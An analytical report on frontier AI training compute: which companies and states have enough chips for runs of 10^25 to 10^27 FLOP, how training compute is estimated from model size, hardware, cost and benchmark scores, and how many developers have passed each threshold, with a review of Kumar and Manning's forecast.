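A developer without a large enough site can split a training run between several. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* calls this a growing focus for the industry and gives Google's clusters around Omaha, Nebraska, and Columbus, Ohio, as examples. Epoch AI lists three Google sites in the Omaha area, in Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs. In mid-2026 they had between 80,000 and 160,000 H100-equivalents each, and about 380,000 together. That is enough for a 10^27 FLOP run if splitting it doesn't reduce efficiency. But training across sites is less efficient, and if it cut the achieved share of peak performance from 40% to 30%, the run would need 386,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the three sites have.

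Some organizations have plenty of chips but no experience training large language models. Tesla has four times the capacity that a 10^26 run requires, but uses it mainly for self-driving cars. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer: "Algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy." An organization could pass a compute threshold with mediocre algorithms, but it would still need engineers who can keep tens of thousands of chips working together for months. An unskilled team might achieve well under 40% of its chips' peak performance, and at 10% it would need four times as many chips as at 40%.

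### States

Companies have replaced governments as the main owners of AI supercomputers. In the data set behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the public share of computing performance fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025, while the private share rose from under 40% to about 80%. The rest belonged to public-private projects. The true shift may be larger, because companies are less likely than governments to publish details of their systems. Epoch AI's more recent ownership figures have no separate category for governments, but the hyperscalers' growing share fits this trend.

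Nvidia has promoted "sovereign AI", its term for projects that governments outside the United States support to build national capacity. These projects made up about 15% of its data center revenue in 2025. However, companies own most of the resulting chips, so the projects add little to what states themselves own. Germany's JUPITER, one of the largest public systems, has 23,536 chips of the H100's generation. That is eight times the number needed for a run of 10^25 and about four-fifths of the number needed for a run of 10^26, so JUPITER could do the larger run in about four months if its scientific users gave up the whole machine.

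A government could also buy chips or seize them. Epoch AI puts the price of a recent GPU at $30,000 to $40,000, so 29,000 chips would cost around $1 billion, which many governments could afford. Building a new site takes longer than getting the chips delivered. Huawei began clearing land for its data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, in October 2023, and the first building was operating 20 months later, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

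A government could get chips faster by seizing them, but a count that allowed for seizure would be almost meaningless. The United States could claim most of the world's chips through the hyperscalers. Malaysia could claim a site at Nusajaya with nearly enough chips for a run of 10^27, though nobody would call Malaysia a frontier developer for that reason. Counting a government for chips that already qualify the company that owns them also makes little sense. It is better to count a state only for the capacity it holds or could rent.

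Plans for national and regional capacity often include chips not yet installed, so the table separates installed from planned capacity. Companies own most of these sites. The planned-capacity figures are Epoch AI's projections.

| Site | Owner | Operating (H100-equivalents) | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhangbei, China | Alibaba | 130,000 (January 2026) | none listed |
| Horinger, China | Huawei | 81,000 (August 2026) | 141,000 in early 2028 |
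| Stargate UAE | G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company | none (June 2026) | 250,000 in December 2026, 2 million in 2028 |
| Sines, Portugal | Nscale, a British cloud company | 32,000 (April 2026) | 470,000 in September 2027 |
| JUPITER, Germany | public | 23,536 chips (2026) | none listed |

In the Gulf and Europe, planned computing capacity is many times larger than what is running. Stargate UAE should eventually have capacity for several training runs of 10^27 FLOP, but Epoch AI lists OpenAI as its user, and Microsoft is the user at Sines, Portugal. Those chips will mostly add to the capacity of American companies already in the count.

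Epoch AI's June list has no sites in Japan, South Korea or India, although its size threshold is lower for sites outside the United States. Nvidia also did not name any of the three among the main sources of its sovereign AI sales, which were Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Their absence from the list is weak evidence, because Epoch AI's tracker covered only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute even after an expansion in September 2026 (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*), and national programmes may be spread over sites too small to appear in it.

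### China

China is the largest holder outside the United States, and estimates of its total differ widely. Epoch AI's ownership data give Chinese companies just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100-equivalents. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and arrives at 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million:

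| Source of compute | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign chip makers | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

A companion article estimated the total from what Chinese models need for training and use, and got nearly the same figure. ChinaTalk still expects its own figure to be right only to within an order of magnitude.

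The total would cover nine or ten runs of 10^27, but no single organization controls it. A Chinese developer would need access to about a tenth of it to do one such run, and neither ChinaTalk nor Epoch AI divides the total by company. Alibaba's Zhangbei site has 45% of the necessary chips. Huawei's Horinger site could do the run in about a year, well past Epoch AI's nine-month economic limit. Epoch AI puts Horinger at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, although Epoch AI's dashboard figure of 1.5 million for Colossus 2 would make it closer to 5%.

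The chips in a training run have to exchange data with one another constantly, but if they are all in one building in Malaysia, it matters little that the engineers are in Beijing. ChinaTalk doubts that the rented capacity is much use for large-scale training because of the delay in sending data between China and data centers abroad, but this objection is weak for that reason. A reader of the article made a similar point, and suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

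There are better reasons to discount the chips inside China. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will still prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. Nvidia doesn't repair smuggled hardware, so large clusters of it are hard to maintain. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export controls, has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the H200, its contemporary, and is better suited to running models than to training them.

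Some Chinese companies claim to have trained large models on domestic chips anyway. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a delivery company, that it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic accelerators. ChinaTalk's conversion rates for Huawei's two main chips, the Ascend 910B and 910C, would make 50,000 of them equivalent to between 17,000 and 38,000 H100s. The number of H100s needed to reach 10^26 in 100 days falls inside that range, so even if Meituan's claim is true, the hardware alone doesn't show whether it could pass 10^26 in that time.

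China's holdings could change quickly if the United States allowed more exports. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so that many would roughly double ChinaTalk's total. The US government had approved licences for some H200 exports by early 2026, but Nvidia had not begun shipping by the end of January. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that "East Data, West Compute", China's state programme for moving computing to its western provinces, aimed for 300 × 10^18 FLOP per second of national capacity by 2025. That target is for 32-bit arithmetic, so it can't be compared directly with H100-equivalents.

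### The capacity count at each level

At least nine organizations had enough chips for a training run of 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2025: the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave, SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. No developer has published a compute figure that high, though GPT-6 Astra may have used that much. Counting only organizations whose laboratories have a record of training models near the frontier leaves five, because CoreWeave and Oracle mainly rent chips out and Epoch AI judges Microsoft's and Amazon's own laboratories much less advanced than Google's and Meta's.

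At 10^26, the list also includes Tesla, Alibaba, Huawei, Nscale and Fluidstack, a cloud company with 110,000 H100-equivalents at one site in New York State in May 2026. That brings the total to 14, or 16 with JUPITER and Voltage Park if runs could last four months. By comparison, at least two developers, xAI and OpenAI, have done training runs estimated to exceed 10^26. The total is probably higher, because there are dozens of smaller cloud companies. CoreWeave has cited an estimate that it is larger than the next 15 in the United States and Europe combined. If so, those 15 average at most about 52,000 H100-equivalents each, so many of them could still have the 29,000 needed.

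A shortage of chips does not explain the low number of 10^26 models. The 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025 could do about 2,000 runs of that size in a year if their owners used them for nothing else, while Epoch AI's median projection is about 30 notable models above 10^26 in total by the start of 2027.

Any organization with $14 million to rent chips and a team that can use them could train a model with 10^25 FLOP. That could easily include hundreds of organizations, too many for a list of names to be useful. The 33 models that Epoch AI listed above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025 came from at most 17 developers, since three companies had made 19 of them. JUPITER alone could do eight runs of that size at once.

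## How training compute is estimated, and what developers have disclosed

Developers rarely publish the compute behind their models, so both counts depend mostly on outside estimates. Of the 33 models that Epoch AI listed above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, only Inflection-2 has a total taken directly from the developer's announcement. Epoch AI rated its evidence as high-precision for nine of the models, low-precision for 14 and speculative for ten. It gave no figure for eight of the speculative models, and listed them because it judged that they were above the threshold.

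### Size, hardware and cost

The best estimates start from the size of the model and the amount of training data. For a language model, the usual approximation is:

training compute = 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

For each token (a word or part of a word), the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's figure.

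Meta published both numbers, but most leading companies publish neither. Many recent models also use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, so the formula must use the number of active parameters. An error in that number enters the estimate twice, because developers usually train bigger models on proportionally more data.

For example, Vladimir Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, which implies 3 × 10^26 FLOP. In December 2026, after Anthropic said that most of its recent models had used less than 10^26 FLOP, he changed his guess to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which implies 7 × 10^25 FLOP (comment in *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong, 2026). Nothing Anthropic had published before then ruled out either guess, and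 they fall on opposite sides of 10^26.

Analysts who know the chips and the length of the run can use the hardware formula instead. Its weakness is that it depends on utilization, which developers seldom disclose. Assuming 50% utilization rather than 30% raises the estimate by two-thirds.

Sometimes compute can be estimated only from the cost of training. Epoch AI used that cost and the prices of a cloud provider, Scaleway, to estimate that Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*. If that means $20 million to $50 million, it would buy between 1.4 and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP at the rental cost calculated earlier, $14 million for every 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic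 gave a similar indication of the cost of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which Epoch AI estimated a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

For many models there is no information about size, chips or cost, so Epoch AI uses test results instead to find models that might have passed 10^25 FLOP and to estimate how much compute those models used.

To find candidates, Epoch AI went through the recent releases of seven companies known to have enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. For other developers' models, the cutoff on each benchmark or leaderboard was the lowest score among three models that Epoch AI already placed above 10^25 (the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra). Any model that matched or beat that score became a candidate. On two Chinese leaderboards, Epoch AI set the cutoff lower, at the scores of models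 just under 10^25, such as Yi Lightning and Llama-3 70B. It also checked the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

Epoch AI then estimated each candidate's compute, from published details if there were any and otherwise from its scores. The score method has four steps:

1. Collect benchmark scores for models whose compute is known.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve that relates compute to score.
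3. Read off the compute that corresponds to the new model's score on each curve.
4. Take the median of the results.

Newer models perform better with the same compute, so Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama-3 family. It tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the remaining models.

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
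|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama-3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama-3 family, smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama-3 family, middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
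| Llama-3 family, largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

The average error was 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. In two of the five tests on models below 10^25, the estimate was above that threshold. In both tests on models above 10^25, the estimate was also above it. Seven tests are too few to prove a bias, but most of the errors were overestimates. The largest overestimate was for DeepSeek-V2, whose designers aimed to make training cheap.

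Errors of this size can change a count of developers. If Epoch AI's mid-2025 estimates were all double the true values, Saudi Aramco, Huawei and Nvidia would drop below 10^25. If they were all triple, Mistral and ByteDance would too. The estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, especially as those for Huawei, Nvidia and ByteDance come from model size and data. The count could also be too low, because Epoch AI named 22 more models that it believed were below 10^25 but couldn't rule out being above it.

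A revised estimate has already changed which developers count as above 10^26. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had no OpenAI model with an estimate that high. The estimate for GPT-4.5 was later revised upward, and that revision alone moved OpenAI across the threshold.

Video models have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. Viewers preferred the output of OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2, and both companies had far more chips than the training required, so Epoch AI judged that both models exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

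### What belongs in the total

Even with perfect information about a training run, analysts would have to decide which compute to count. Post-training hardly mattered when it used a hundredth as much compute as pre-training, but counting it can now determine whether a model passes a threshold. A model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and 4 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning passes 10^26 only if the total includes both.

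Epoch AI counts models built on the same base as one, as with DeepSeek-V3 and R1, partly because it expects that EU regulators won't treat most adapted versions as separate models. That rule is hard to apply when a developer doesn't say which base it used. Epoch AI lists GPT-4o and two reasoning models, o1 and o3, separately. OpenAI has since published figures for how well its base models predict text, and they are almost identical for all three, as one would expect if the models shared a base.

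Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet look like a similar pair. Epoch AI's training compute estimate is slightly lower for 3.7 Sonnet than for 3.5 Sonnet, which can't be right if Anthropic made the later model by training the earlier one further.

A developer can also continue pre-training an old base model. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic both do this, and guesses that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is a further-trained Fable 5 rather than a new base. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP to train a base model and adds 5 × 10^25 a year later, neither run reaches 10^26, but the model's training compute is 1.2 × 10^26. An outsider who saw only the second run would leave the developer out of a count of those above 10^26.

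Number format mainly affects estimates that start from hardware. The size-and-data formula counts operations, so it gives the same total for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. The format matters more in the hardware formula with newer chips. By Nesov's figures, 8-bit arithmetic is 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit on Nvidia's new Rubin generation, up from twice as fast on earlier chips. An analyst who assumed 8-bit training on Rubin chips would estimate 3 × 10^26 FLOP for a 16-bit run that used 7 × 10^25.

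### GPT-5

OpenAI had trained each of its main GPT models with roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. The publication Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue that pattern. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier.

There are two compatible explanations for the drop in training compute. One is a shortage of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI calculated that a run a hundred times the size of GPT-4's would take 800,000 H100s for months, far more than he thought OpenAI had at the start of 2025. The other is that pre-training had become an inefficient use of compute. Josh You believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model, and extra post-training offered similar gains with much less compute. Epoch AI's researchers thought the drop was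 temporary and expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

OpenAI never published either total, but it has released indirect evidence. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pre-training loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a base model predicts text that it hasn't seen, so lower is better. The newsletter writer thezvi noted that, except for GPT-4.5, loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. One would expect this pattern if OpenAI pre-trained GPT-4.5 on a much larger scale than the models before and after it, including GPT-5.

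The evidence is only suggestive. Better data and algorithms also lower loss, and OpenAI says it tested on a small amount of text. GPT-4o also divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and it's unclear whether the chart corrects for this.

Estimating training compute from benchmark scores would wrongly suggest that GPT-5 used more than GPT-4.5, because GPT-5 scored higher on many tasks. Epoch AI avoids this mistake by not applying the method to reasoning models, but most leading models are now reasoning models, and for those it relies on looser arguments. For example, it put Gemini 2.5 Pro above 10^25 FLOP because Google had plenty of chips and probably built the model on a base at least as good as Gemini 1.5 Pro's.

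### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported, and that "in many cases they used considerably less". Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, made the same statement on X that day and said that it covered some of the models that had advanced the frontier. He added that the figure includes post-training, according to backslashN.

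The statement covers only Claude models released in 2026. It leaves out the three unreleased models in Kaplan's charts, from August, September and November, even though the November model outscored every model Anthropic was selling. It gives no compute figure for any single model and doesn't identify or count the ones above 10^26. "Most" could leave out one model or several, and a majority is easy to reach because a small, cheap model counts as much as a large one.

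Nesov thinks Anthropic's statement is consistent with its largest lines, Mythos and Fable, being above 10^26 FLOP, probably along with Opus 5.5, and several earlier Opus models being below. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, had speculated that Mythos took around 10^27 FLOP, because Anthropic's total supply of compute was large enough for such a run by the end of 2025. But a company's supply only limits how large its runs can be, and Anthropic's statement shows that it trained several strong models with a small part of what it had.

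Anthropic has offered no evidence that outsiders can check, and the disclosure supports its own advice to lawmakers that a 10^26 threshold misses capable models. However, McCandlish said publishing the information hurt Anthropic competitively, and the lower threshold Anthropic favours would probably affect it more than most developers (IT之家). He believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals but can't see their data, so other companies' figures can't be inferred from Anthropic's.

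The disclosure changes the count of models more than the count of developers. Anthropic needs only one run above 10^26 to be counted as a developer over that threshold, and the word "most" in the disclosure suggests it had at least one. In mid-2025, Anthropic's inclusion was based on a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, within a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The disclosure doesn't cover Opus 4 because the model came out in 2025.

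### Algorithmic efficiency and the fixed count

Kaplan attributes the low figures to better algorithms, which he says have driven most of the recent growth in capability. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any run above 10^26, even if it put no limits on its research, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). It would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

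His data show how far capability can rise without a better base model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a pre-training loss of 0.279, but they score 130, 133 and 140.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 has a worse pre-training loss than GPT-4.5 (0.902 against 0.876) but a much better score (149 against 137). Capability has also grown faster while compute has kept to its trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

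METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, spent about 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. On 5 November 2026 it reported that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the range for that estimate as about 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). It thought most of the acceleration probably came from using AI to do the research.

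METR's finding covers only the acceleration in Anthropic's progress, so training compute could have kept growing at its old rate and contributed as much as before. Outsiders also have to trust METR's judgement, because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

If efficiency keeps improving, compute estimates based on an old link between scores and compute will be too high for newer models. Suppose the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of e each year. A model that matches the score of one released n years earlier then needs only 1/e^n as much compute. The table shows the compute of a newer model whose score matches that of an older model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

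| Years between the models | Efficiency doubles each year | Triples | Quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 |

The right rate is uncertain. Amodei guessed in early 2025 that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year, but some of that drop probably comes from cheaper chips. Nesov thinks the methods developers found in 2026 gave about a threefold gain. With a threefold gain each year, an estimate based on two-year-old models would be nine times too high, far more than the average error of a factor of 2.2 in Epoch AI's tests.

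Epoch AI's bar for finding candidates has the same problem. Inflection-2 came out in November 2023 and was trained with 10^25 FLOP. If efficiency improves threefold each year, a developer could match its scores three years later with about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 100 days on roughly 110 H100s at the rate used earlier. Hundreds of organizations have that many chips. By December 2026, many models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP would therefore pass the bar, and an analyst who relied on scores alone would overstate the fixed count.

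Epoch AI declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's training compute from its benchmark scores because progress in algorithms would have made the estimate too high. It was less careful with Inflection-2.5. Inflection said the model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's own estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI raised the figure to 10^25 because the model outperformed Inflection-2, which had used that much.

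Efficiency doesn't necessarily make the largest runs smaller, since a developer can use the saved compute to train a better model. Nesov estimates that if Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, matching it with the 2026 methods would still take about 10^26, and he expects Anthropic's next large model to use about 1.5 × 10^27. Efficiency affects estimates most for followers, who can match last year's scores with a fraction of the compute.

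Undisclosed runs, by contrast, bias the count downward. Epoch AI searches public releases, so it can't find models that companies use only internally, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with their strongest. The number of organizations past a fixed threshold doesn't change if the company already qualifies with another model, but it would leave out a smaller developer whose only qualifying model is unreleased.

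## How many developers have passed 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

Nobody has published a running count of developers above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, but there are published counts of models, based on Epoch AI's database. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports 4 models above 10^25 FLOP for 2023, 24 by the end of 2024, and about 30 by April 2025. Of these 30 or so, 2 were also above 10^26 and 6 had come out in the previous two months.

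The latest full list, with 33 models, was unchanged on Epoch AI's page in November 2026. Its newest model dates from about mid-2025, so the public record is roughly eighteen months behind. Epoch AI aims to add major models to its main database within two weeks of release, but its charts show only models with a compute estimate, and a model whose developer has disclosed nothing often has none. None of the ten short analyses published in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* between mid-September and mid-November 2026 updates the count.

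### From models to developers

Anyone can convert models to developers using Epoch AI's public data file, which has a row for each model. DataHub, a site that republishes data sets, describes its columns. The conversion needs the organization, its country, the publication date, the training compute and the base model. The steps are:

1. Keep every model with training compute at or above the threshold, plus those without a figure that Epoch AI judges to be above it.
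2. Drop any model built on a base that is already on the list.
3. Group the rest by organization, merging different names for the same company.
4. Take the earliest model in each group.

Grouping models by developer takes some judgement. Google's models may appear under Google, DeepMind or Google DeepMind, depending on the date. Rahman and colleagues treated DeepMind as British until it merged with Google Brain in April 2023 and as multinational afterwards. They also counted a model with several developers once for each developer, which could credit a minor partner with a run it didn't lead.

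Epoch AI uses two columns to mark models as "estimated" or "maybe" over 10^25 FLOP. In DataHub's March 2026 copy, only the frontier models file has those columns, and that file covers models that were among the largest when they came out. A company that first reached 10^25 in 2026 would be missing from it, because by then a model needed far more compute to qualify.

Applying the steps to the 33 models gives 12 developers. The compute figures are estimates, except the one for Inflection-2, which its developer announced. A dash means the developer has no model with a published estimate above 10^26.

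| Developer | Country | First model above 10^25 | Released | FLOP | Epoch AI's rating of the evidence | First model above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | low-precision | GPT-4.5, February 2025, about 4 × 10^26 (revised) |
| Inflection AI | US | Inflection-2 | November 2023 | 1.0 × 10^25 | high-precision | – |
| Google DeepMind | UK and US | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | low-precision | – |
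| Zhipu AI, now Z.ai | China | GLM-4 | January 2024 | 1.2 × 10^25 | high-precision | – |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | low-precision | – |
| Anthropic | US | Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 | low-precision | Claude Opus 4, May 2025, 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) |
| Saudi Aramco | Saudi Arabia | Metabrain | 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | low-precision | – |
| Nvidia | US | Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10^25 | high-precision | – |
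| Meta | US | Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | high-precision | – |
| xAI | US | Grok-2 | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10^25 | high-precision | Grok-3, February 2025, about 3 × 10^26 (revised) |
| ByteDance | China | Doubao-pro | 2024 | 2.5 × 10^25 | high-precision | – |
| Huawei | China | Pangu Ultra | April 2025 | 1.1 × 10^25 | high-precision | – |

Epoch AI has a high-precision estimate for at least one model from seven of the 12 developers, but for none from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Few people doubt that those three belong on the list. It is less certain that companies such as Saudi Aramco and Huawei do, because their estimates are only 10% above the threshold. The list could also be missing developers. The 22 models that Epoch AI couldn't rule out include Kling, a video generator from the Chinese company Kuaishou, which isn't on the list.

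Sorting the 33 models by release date gives a rough series of developers:

| Date | Models above 10^25 | Developers above 10^25 | Models per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 4 | 3 | 1.3 |
| End of 2024 | 21 | 11 | 1.9 |
| Mid-2025 | 33 | 12 | 2.8 |

The figure for 2024 is 21, down from Epoch AI's earlier count of 24, presumably because it has since revised some estimates or merged some entries. Eight developers first passed 10^25 FLOP in 2024. In the first half of 2025, the number of models above that threshold rose by 12, or more than half, but Huawei was the only new developer. The other 11 models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

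Some of that slowdown may come from how Epoch AI searched, since it reviewed seven well-equipped companies thoroughly and the rest briefly. But part of it looks real, because several strong Chinese developers had stayed below 10^25 FLOP, including DeepSeek, whose V2 used about 10^24, and Alibaba, whose Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24.

The number of developers past 10^25 FLOP has almost certainly risen since mid-2025. Alibaba came within a fifth of the threshold with that model, and its Zhangbei site has about 45 times the chips needed for a 100-day run of 10^25. If Meituan trained on 50,000 domestic accelerators, it would have passed 10^25 in under three weeks even at the lowest conversion rate. But having enough chips doesn't prove that a run took place, and the only count backed by model-by-model evidence is still 12.

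### Above 10^26

There is much less evidence at 10^26 FLOP. Kumar and Manning counted two models above this threshold in April 2025, and Epoch AI's mid-2025 list also had two, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4. These can't be the same two models, because Opus 4 came out in May. Besides Grok-3, Kumar and Manning probably counted GPT-4.5, which the mid-2025 list put below 10^26 and a later revision put back above it.

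With that revision, three developers have a model with an estimate above 10^26 FLOP: xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. The first two are fairly secure. Anthropic is likely but less certain, because its inclusion depends on a speculative estimate and on the word "most" in the company's December statement. Google is not counted because Epoch AI's list has no compute figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro or 2.5 Pro, although a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would have taken less than 2% of DeepMind's chips at the end of 2025. It would not be surprising if Google and Meta had also passed 10^26.

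### Kumar and Manning's forecast

Iyngkarran Kumar of the University of Edinburgh and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI forecast how many models regulators would have to deal with under fixed compute thresholds. They fitted their forecast to 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023, leaving out 2024 because the database they used was still missing many of that year's smaller models.

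Kumar and Manning begin with the total compute used for AI, which grows about 4.1 times a year in their median case. This is a weighted average of two rates. Training compute in the database had grown 6.3 times a year, while Romeo Dean's compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, has compute for AI growing 3.4 times a year. Dean's rate combines yearly growth of 2.25 times in the stock of chips and 1.5 times in the share of that stock used for AI. Kumar and Manning gave his rate three times the weight of the historical one, a choice they call subjective.

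Next they assign 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, to training models for release. The rest goes to experiments and to running models for users.

Then they divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In past years, the share that went to models no bigger than a fraction m of the year's largest run was close to m^k, with k between 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest run get 90% of the compute, the next factor of ten gets 9%, and the one below that gets 0.9%. Each of these bands gets a tenth of the compute of the band above, but its models are also a tenth of the size, so every band has the same number of models.

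That number depends on the largest run's share of the year's training compute, s. The top band gets 0.9 of the compute, and a typical model in it is about 1/√10, or 0.32, of the size of the largest run. So:

models per band each year ≈ 0.9 / (0.32 × s) ≈ 2.8 / s

There are about 6 models in each band if the largest run takes half of all training compute, and about 57 if it takes 5%. Historically, the largest run's share has mostly been between 10% and 46%. Kumar and Manning drew values for this share between 5% and 50%, ran the simulation 1,000 times, and reported the median and a 90% range.

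| End of year | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 | Models above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The medians correspond to about 15 models per band each year. If the largest run grows 4.1-fold a year, the gap between a fixed threshold and the largest run widens by log10(4.1), or 0.6 of a band, so each year should add about nine more models than the year before. This is consistent with the forecast additions above 10^25 FLOP of 22, 32, 40 and 48, which rise by 8 to 10 a year. The count grows by more each year, but its percentage growth falls from 96% in 2025 to 41% in 2028.

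Kumar and Manning interpret a share s of 50% as room for at most two developers at the largest scale, and 5% as room for 20. Because they expected more companies to train at that scale, they gave low shares more weight for 2025 to 2028. Without that adjustment, their medians for 2028 fall from 165 to 137 at 10^25 and from 81 to 68 at 10^26. The forecast partly assumes that more developers will reach the largest scale, so it can't be used as evidence that they are doing so.

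Other assumptions matter more. If k is between 0.5 and 0.7, which gives smaller models a bigger share, the median number of models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028 rises to 359. If training gets 90% of compute at first and 70% later, as in an economic model by Epoch AI, the median is 221. The paper prints the same numbers for a test with k between 0.7 and 0.9, which is probably a copying mistake, because they include 46 models for 2024, while the values of k on either side give 23 and 19.

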